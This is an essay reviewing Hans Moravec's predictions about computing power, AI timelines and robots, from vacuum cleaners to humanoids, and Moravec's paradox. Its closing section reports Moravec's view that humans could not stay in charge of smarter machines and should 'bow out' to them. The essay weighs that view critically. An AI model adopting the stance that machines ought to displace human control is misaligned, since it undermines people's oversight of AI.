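Wlodzislaw Duch recalled that the Fifth Generation project, a Japanese effort to build computers for AI, was promoted for its speed in logical inferences but achieved little. He thought speed would not solve problems such as common sense, the representation of time and space, and the role of the body. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only about a thousand times smaller than a person's, while computers had been too weak by a factor of a hundred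 million.

That is a good reason to think scale is necessary, but Duch had already called speed "just one necessary condition". Structure turned out to matter too, since nearly all leading AI models use some form of the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017.

### Who paid for the big computers?

Moravec's clearest mistake was about money. In the 1998 essay he asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to develop "one ersatz-human". David Villa offered two reasons: to prove it could be done, and because slightly more money might produce a machine cleverer than people, which could then improve itself. Moravec replied that it would take an investment of at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and that nobody with that much money saw a need for it. He compared AI to atomic physics before the Second World War, an oddball interest with little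 support.

Hardware for a leading model can now cost billions of dollars, according to Epoch AI. In the institute's sales data, spending on AI chips rose sixteenfold after adjustment for inflation, from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The performance each dollar bought grew only about two and a half times. Moravec had told Villa that time brought exponential gains, compared to "the merely linear increases bought by money", but over those three years higher spending added far more computing power than improvements in performance per dollar did.

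His own essay contains the answer to his question about the ersatz human. Two paragraphs later, he predicts that large computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in a robot, will process the training data, and that the makers will then copy the result into any number of cheaper machines. AI companies now do much the same, except that many customers use the finished model over the internet. Moravec compared the cost of the supercomputer with the value of one person's work, but because the result can be copied, he should have compared it with the value of all the copies.

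He also underestimated how much computing power training would take. At the performance per dollar of late 2025, $1 billion of AI chips has a peak speed of about 9 × 10^19 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, nearly 900,000 times his figure for the brain. A computer fast enough to run a mind may be far too slow to train one, which helps to explain why human-level AI did not appear in the mid-2000s, when the largest supercomputers first passed 10^14 operations a second.

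Moravec allowed for a different outcome. He told Hanson that "Microsoft or someone else" might give its researchers much more computing power, and he told Villa that market forces could generate investment "dwarfing any government program". He expected robots to attract that investment.

### AI in late 2026

The strongest models of late 2026 are better than nearly everyone at mathematics and programming, but they do not yet match people across the whole range of mental tasks. This is consistent with Moravec's schedule, which allowed twenty years between the hardware and the AI. If counted from the release of the RTX 5090 in January 2025, that period would end in about 2045.

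### Did *Mind Children* predict AI by 2010?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), a writer on the dangers of AI, made the best-known attack on Moravec's record in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. In an invented dialogue, a character called Moravec announces in 1988 that *Mind Children* projects "strong AI" for around 2010. Several readers objected that the book made no such prediction.

The book's wording supports them. Kirkus Reviews quoted its opening in 1988: "robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years", or by 2038. The 2010 date is for a $10 million supercomputer with the necessary speed, and the same sentence gives 2030 for a $1,000 personal computer. Moravec caused some of the confusion by heading a section about computing power "Human equivalence in 40 years". A description on the LibraryThing page for *Mind Children* also predicts human equivalence within forty years,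 including the capacity to reason. One could therefore defend 2028, but not 2010, as the book's date for AI.

Moravec tied progress in AI to the computers that ordinary researchers could afford, and he expected supercomputers to be used for other work. This counts against a reply Yudkowsky could make, that if computing power determines when AI arrives, AI should follow the first computer that is powerful enough.

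Yudkowsky's main argument still holds despite the misreading. He argues that the date of AI depends on how much computing power is available, how quickly people learn about minds and algorithms, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of that knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate only the available power. The rapid fall in the price of achieving a given test score suggests that the requirement keeps changing, and a forecast that fixes it at the brain's level does not account for this.

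The 1978 version of Moravec's *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* would have suited Yudkowsky's purpose better. In it, Moravec supposed that in ten years the hardware would be ready, software would have kept pace, and "machines able to think as well as humans" would begin to appear. He presented this as a supposition, but in the introduction he also wrote of achieving human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". In 1988, when the ten years ended, he published *Mind Children*, in which he allowed another fifty years.

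## What did Moravec expect of robots, and what has happened?

Moravec expected robots to reach human intelligence by retracing animal evolution, from lizard to mouse to monkey to person, at roughly one step per decade. Robots that do a single job, such as cleaning floors or moving warehouse shelves, have sold in large numbers, but the first step, a general-purpose robot that he once expected by 2010, is still at an early stage. AI programs without bodies can now do much of the reasoning that he expected to come last.

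### Four generations

Moravec's "universal robot" would be a mass-produced mobile robot that people could program for almost any simple physical job. He named it by analogy with the computer, which is universal because it can run any program. His 1991 essay *The Universal Robot* explains the generations of robots using the example of a robot that bangs its elbow while making beef Stroganoff. *Rise of the Robots*, his December 1999 magazine article, matches each generation with an animal and a computing speed, based on his retina estimate.

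The first generation has the mind of a lizard and 5,000 MIPS. It runs a fixed program, doing step A, then B, then C. If its elbow hits a cabinet while it chops the beef, the same thing will happen every time, and the owner must find it another place to work or "beg the software manufacturer for a fix".

The second generation, which Moravec compares to a mouse, has 100,000 MIPS and can choose between options at each step, such as chopping with the right hand or the left. Each option has a weight that determines how strongly the robot favours it. Some programs detect trouble, such as collisions, and lower the weights of whatever the robot has just done. Others detect good results, such as a job finished efficiently, and raise them. If the robot knocks into things often enough while chopping with its right hand, it switches to its left. Its owner could also train it by saying "good" and "bad".

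Moravec's third-generation robot, comparable to a monkey and running at 5 million MIPS, would practise tasks in simulation. Before cooking a meal, it would cook it many times in a simulated kitchen, where each knock would change its weights just as a real one would, so it would get the job right the first time it really cooked. The simulation would need a lot of background knowledge, such as what a cupboard probably contains and how hard to turn a tap. By 1999 Moravec wanted it to model people too. If someone asked why there were candles on the table, the robot could use its model of its owner to answer that the owner likes candlelit dinners.

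The fourth generation, with 100 million MIPS, would add human reasoning. Existing reasoning programs needed people to give them small amounts of tidy information, and could not use large amounts of noisy camera data. The simulator would turn the images into facts they could use, such as that a knife is on the counter. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec compared this to a 1959 geometry program by Herbert Gelernter, which checked statements against a diagram before trying to prove them.

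### The dates move

| Text | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Universal Robot* (1991) | 2000–2010, 1,000 MIPS | 2010–2020 | 2020–2030 | 2030–2040 |
| *Rise of the Robots* (1999) | by 2010, 5,000 MIPS | no date, 100,000 MIPS | no date, 5 million MIPS | by 2040, 100 million MIPS |
| *Robots, After All* (2003) | about 2020, 10,000 MIPS | by about 2033, 300,000 MIPS | by about 2043, 10 million MIPS | by about 2053, 300 million MIPS |
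| *Rise of the Robots*, updated (2008) | by 2010, 20,000 MIPS | no date, 100,000 MIPS | no date, 5 million MIPS | by 2040, 100 million MIPS |

The delay first appears in material for a 2000 talk, *Robots*. The abstract dates the first universal robots to "sometime after 2010", and the slides date them to 2020. Yet in his December 2000 essay, Moravec still expected them by 2010. In *Robots, After All*, Moravec (2003) settled on 2020 and allowed about another 30 years for the remaining generations. He also raised the requirement for a human-level robot to 300 million MIPS, but did not explain why this differed from the same article's figure of almost 100 million for the brain.

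The 2008 update, Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, returns to the dates 2010 and 2040. Most of its wording is from 1999, so the dates may be left over from then. But someone revised the computing power needed for a lizard-like robot to 20,000 MIPS, twenty times the 1991 figure for a reptile-like robot. Moravec's laboratory had 1,000 MIPS by 2000 and used it to build detailed 3D maps of rooms. By then he was comparing that much computing power to a guppy's. When computers reached the speed he had set for the first generation and the robot did not appear, he raised the speed. This counts against his view that computing power was the main thing holding robots back.

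### Vacuum cleaners

Moravec made his commercial forecasts about simpler machines. *Autonomous Free-Ranging Utility Robots for Mass Market before 2005* (Moravec, 1998) proposed a company to develop a basketball-sized "navigation head" with cameras on all sides and 1,000 MIPS of computing. Manufacturers would attach it to existing factory vehicles, and Moravec thought it could expand the market for them tenfold. A home vacuum cleaner would follow. By June 2003, the deadline on his home page was 2010 rather than 2005.

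In Moravec's experience, customers sent back robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner, but six months of good service "earned the machines a sick day". Research robots with flat, two-dimensional maps ran into trouble within hours or days. Moravec expected 3D maps, which hold about a thousand times as much information, to make robots reliable enough for customers. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 4* (Moravec, 1998) describes a vacuum cleaner called Dustbot that would memorise a home in 3D, clean it room by room, recharge itself and empty its own dust at a docking station.

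iRobot's Roomba, the robot that created the market, did almost none of this. It went on sale in 2002 for about $200 and bounced around a room more or less at random. That year Moravec called such simple navigation "a serious impediment", and in the 2008 article he described the Roomba as a "simple beast" that could get trapped in clutter. Even so, iRobot sold millions of them before 2010. Moravec had taken his standard of reliability from factories, where a stuck robot holds up the work, but people at home could simply free a stuck Roomba.

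Moravec's forecast of mass-market utility robots before 2010 came true if the Roomba counts, and it seems that it should, since it is a cheap machine that cleans millions of floors. Robots closer to his own design came later. In 2010 Neato began selling a vacuum that mapped rooms with a laser, and in 2018, thirteen years after his first deadline, iRobot introduced one that remembered the layout of a home and emptied itself.

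He also expected sales of robot vacuum cleaners to fund the next robots, which would have arms for dusting, scrubbing and picking things up, and each generation to fund the next until the universal robot. This has barely started. In 2025 the Chinese company Roborock began selling a vacuum with a small arm that can lift objects of up to 300 grams, such as socks. iRobot, which had sold more than 40 million robots, filed for bankruptcy that December.

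### Warehouses and roads

Seegrid, the company Moravec co-founded, also took longer than planned. In 2003 he expected its first cart in about a year, but by late 2007 the company had sold only its first dozen robots. These were "tuggers", which pull loads around factories and warehouses. A worker walks a tugger along its route once. Using four cameras, the tugger picks out a few thousand distinctive patches about once a second, and it combines them into a chain of 3D maps, each covering about 30 metres. On later trips it compares its camera images with those maps, which lets it cope with changed lighting and objects that have moved. Moravec had promised this technique, but it needed about 5,000 MIPS, five times his estimate.

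Moravec believed that the cost of preparing buildings for robots would keep the market small, but warehouse robots have become a huge business, largely in buildings prepared for them. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot. Most of these robots navigate by reading coded markers on the floor, in areas closed to people. Because Amazon builds warehouses by the hundred, it was cheaper to adapt the buildings to the robots.

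Driverless cars show how long it can take to make a mostly reliable robot reliable enough to work without a driver. In his 1999 article, Moravec described Navlab V, a Carnegie Mellon vehicle that crossed the United States in 1995 with a 25-MIPS laptop. It steered itself more than 95% of the time but needed a human driver for the rest. Waymo, Google's sister company, began offering driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in 2020, and gave about 14 million rides in 2025. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million driverless miles with those for human drivers and found 92% fewer injury claims for the driverless cars. These cars see far better than Moravec expected his lizard-level robots to, but they do only one job.

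### Humanoids and household chores

In 2010, the original deadline for the first generation, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had a $400,000 robot that could fold towels. In a test, it folded all 50 towels, taking an average of nearly 25 minutes each.

Humanoid robots now come closest to Moravec's design, and there are still few of them. Market researchers estimate that 10,000 to 20,000 were shipped worldwide in 2025, many of them to laboratories and for exhibitions. In factories and warehouses they mostly do narrow jobs. By November 2025, Digit, a two-legged robot from Agility Robotics, had moved 100,000 plastic bins in about seventeen months of commercial work at a warehouse in Georgia, an average of about 200 a day.

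In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried one, a person controlled it remotely for every chore, and it took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. Robots working alone did poorly that year in the BEHAVIOR challenge, a more systematic test organised by Stanford researchers. Teams had to complete 50 household tasks in simulated homes, with 200 human demonstrations of each task to learn from. The winner scored 26%, including credit for tasks it only partly finished.

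Robots no longer lack computing power by Moravec's measure. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots that went on sale in August 2025 for $3,499, does about 8 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers, or roughly 8 million MIPS, which is more than his figure for a monkey. Its peak speed is about twenty times his figure for a person when it works with the very short numbers that AI programs can use. Robots with this hardware still struggle with chores he expected robots with a lizard's computing power to do.

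### Do robots now learn as he expected?

Today's robots learn chores mainly by imitation. People operate a robot by remote control, or wear sensors while they do the task, and a neural network learns to produce similar movements from similar camera images. For walking and balance, developers rely on trial and error in simulation. In 2021, Nikita Rudin and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Nvidia simulated thousands of copies of a four-legged robot at once and rewarded the ones that moved well. After about twenty minutes of training, they had a program that could walk the simulated robot across rough ground, and it then worked on the real robot.

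Training in simulation has the main benefit of Moravec's third generation, since the robot's mistakes do no damage. But he wanted the robot to rehearse in a model of its owner's kitchen just before cooking there. Developers instead train it at the factory, in thousands of varied simulated settings, and hope that the real kitchen resembles some of them. If it hits its elbow on an unusual cabinet, it generally has to wait for a software update to correct the problem, as in his first generation. Meta's V-JEPA 2, a 2025 program that learned from video, is closer to his idea. It predicts the results of several possible arm movements and chooses the one that should bring the robot nearest its goal. In laboratories it had not seen before, it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects successfully 65% to 80% of the time.

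Robot makers have mostly skipped Moravec's second generation, which he expected in the 2010s and which would learn from reward and punishment on the job. The closest product on sale that decade was Sony's robot dog Aibo, which does no chores but changes its habits when its owner praises or scolds it.

### Moravec's paradox

To explain why chores are so hard for robots, Moravec noted that around 1970 reasoning programs worked about as well and as fast as college freshmen, while programs that controlled robot arms took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. The contrast remained in 1991. Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's top 100 chess players, but roboticists could offer only "a complex and unreliable machine" for moving the pieces.

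Moravec concluded that "reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting", a claim now known as Moravec's paradox. Animals have depended on sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, and evolution has made large parts of the brain extremely good at them. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and people are bad at it in absolute terms. They don't notice, because until recently they had nothing to compare themselves with. He estimated that an average computer in 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

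Moravec's observation has held up better than his explanation. If robots had lacked only the computing power that evolution built into the brain, they should have improved sharply once they had enough of it. Data now seems at least as important. AI developers could train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, and a computer can check a proof or a chess move millions of times a day. Nobody had a comparable record of what hands feel when they fold a shirt, and a real robot can collect one only in real time and breaks things in the process.

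### The rising water

In his 1998 essay, Moravec turned the paradox into a forecast by comparing advancing computer performance to a rising flood. He put theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks, which he expected the water to cover by about 2048.

Moravec was right that machines would get good at mathematics before manual work. AI now proves major theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, while robots still struggle to handle dishes. But theorems vary more in difficulty than he thought. He treated theorem proving as moderately hard for machines, and his example was EQP, a program that proved a 60-year-old conjecture in algebra in 1996 after five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. AI needed another three decades, and vastly more computing, to reach the most famous problems.

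Machines learned to converse earlier in the sequence than Moravec expected. He thought they would "interact as intelligently as any human on any subject" only after they had mastered the hardest human skills. Chatbots, which learned from text, reached fluent conversation on almost any subject before machines had mastered hand-eye coordination. One could argue in his defense that social interaction also includes reading a face or knowing when to leave a room. But he grouped ordinary talk with walking, as an ancient skill that machines would master late.

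This also contradicted his view of how general intelligence would arrive. In 1991 he expected "the fastest progress on the hardest problems" to come from robotics. Machines would first acquire perception and common sense by dealing with the physical world, and reasoning would come last. He thought conventional AI had imitated only about a millionth of human thought. He also included neural nets among the "well publicized fads" of the 1980s, which produced simple demonstrations and then failed on real problems.

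Moravec expected reasoning programs and robots to merge, with the robots providing the common sense. In practice, robots have benefited from what neural networks learn from the web. In 2023 Google DeepMind took a network trained on web text and pictures and trained it further to control a robot arm. The resulting system, RT-2, succeeded in 62% of tests in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which had learned mainly from robot data.

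### What would become of people?

Moravec did not think humans could stay in charge of machines as clever as themselves. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) argued that however benevolent the machines were, people would "simply be outclassed". Machines would be cheaper to make and maintain, would work tirelessly, and could redesign themselves. They could also live in places where keeping a human alive is very expensive, above all in space. Communities with more machines and fewer people would grow faster, and in the long run the ratio of people to machines would approach zero.

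He thought this "may not be as bad as it sounds". People die anyway, but their children and culture outlast them, so they should be glad to see that culture become as capable as possible. Holding it back would be "an almost certain recipe for long term suicide", because a virus, an asteroid or some other disaster would eventually destroy a civilisation that had stayed small. Anyone who wanted to keep up could move into a machine. A robot surgeon would replace the brain with a simulation, a small clump of neurons at a time, while the patient stayed awake and checked that nothing felt different.

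By 1991 he was calling the machines "a worthy successor" to humanity. For those who made the transfer, he saw them as humanity freed of some inherited limits. His later essays give a larger place to people who stay as they are. In 1999 he imagined these people living like comfortable retirees while companies ran without human employees. In 2000 he suggested building "tame" superintelligences to look after them, though only "for a while", and wrote that people should "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

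In an excerpt from a 1995 *Wired* interview kept by Elon University, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, complains that Moravec's *Mind Children* is as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Moravec answers such fears in Elon University's *Superhumanism*, saying that robots would no more mean human extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents.

That comparison depends on the robots having minds, and an argument by the philosopher John Searle implies that they would not. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following written rules. The person seems to understand Chinese but does not, and Searle held that the same is true of any computer running a program. If he is right, the robots Moravec expected to succeed humans could preserve all human knowledge without having minds to understand it.

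Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999*, replied to a reviewer who had called the argument devastating. He calculated that a person following such rules would need perhaps 50,000 years, and billions of notes, to produce one second of intelligent conversation. His own figure for the brain, at one step per second, implies about three million years. Nobody can picture a process on that scale, so the feeling that it contains no understanding is poor evidence. But the reply only removes a reason for doubt, and his case for bowing out needs a positive reason to think that the machines would have minds.
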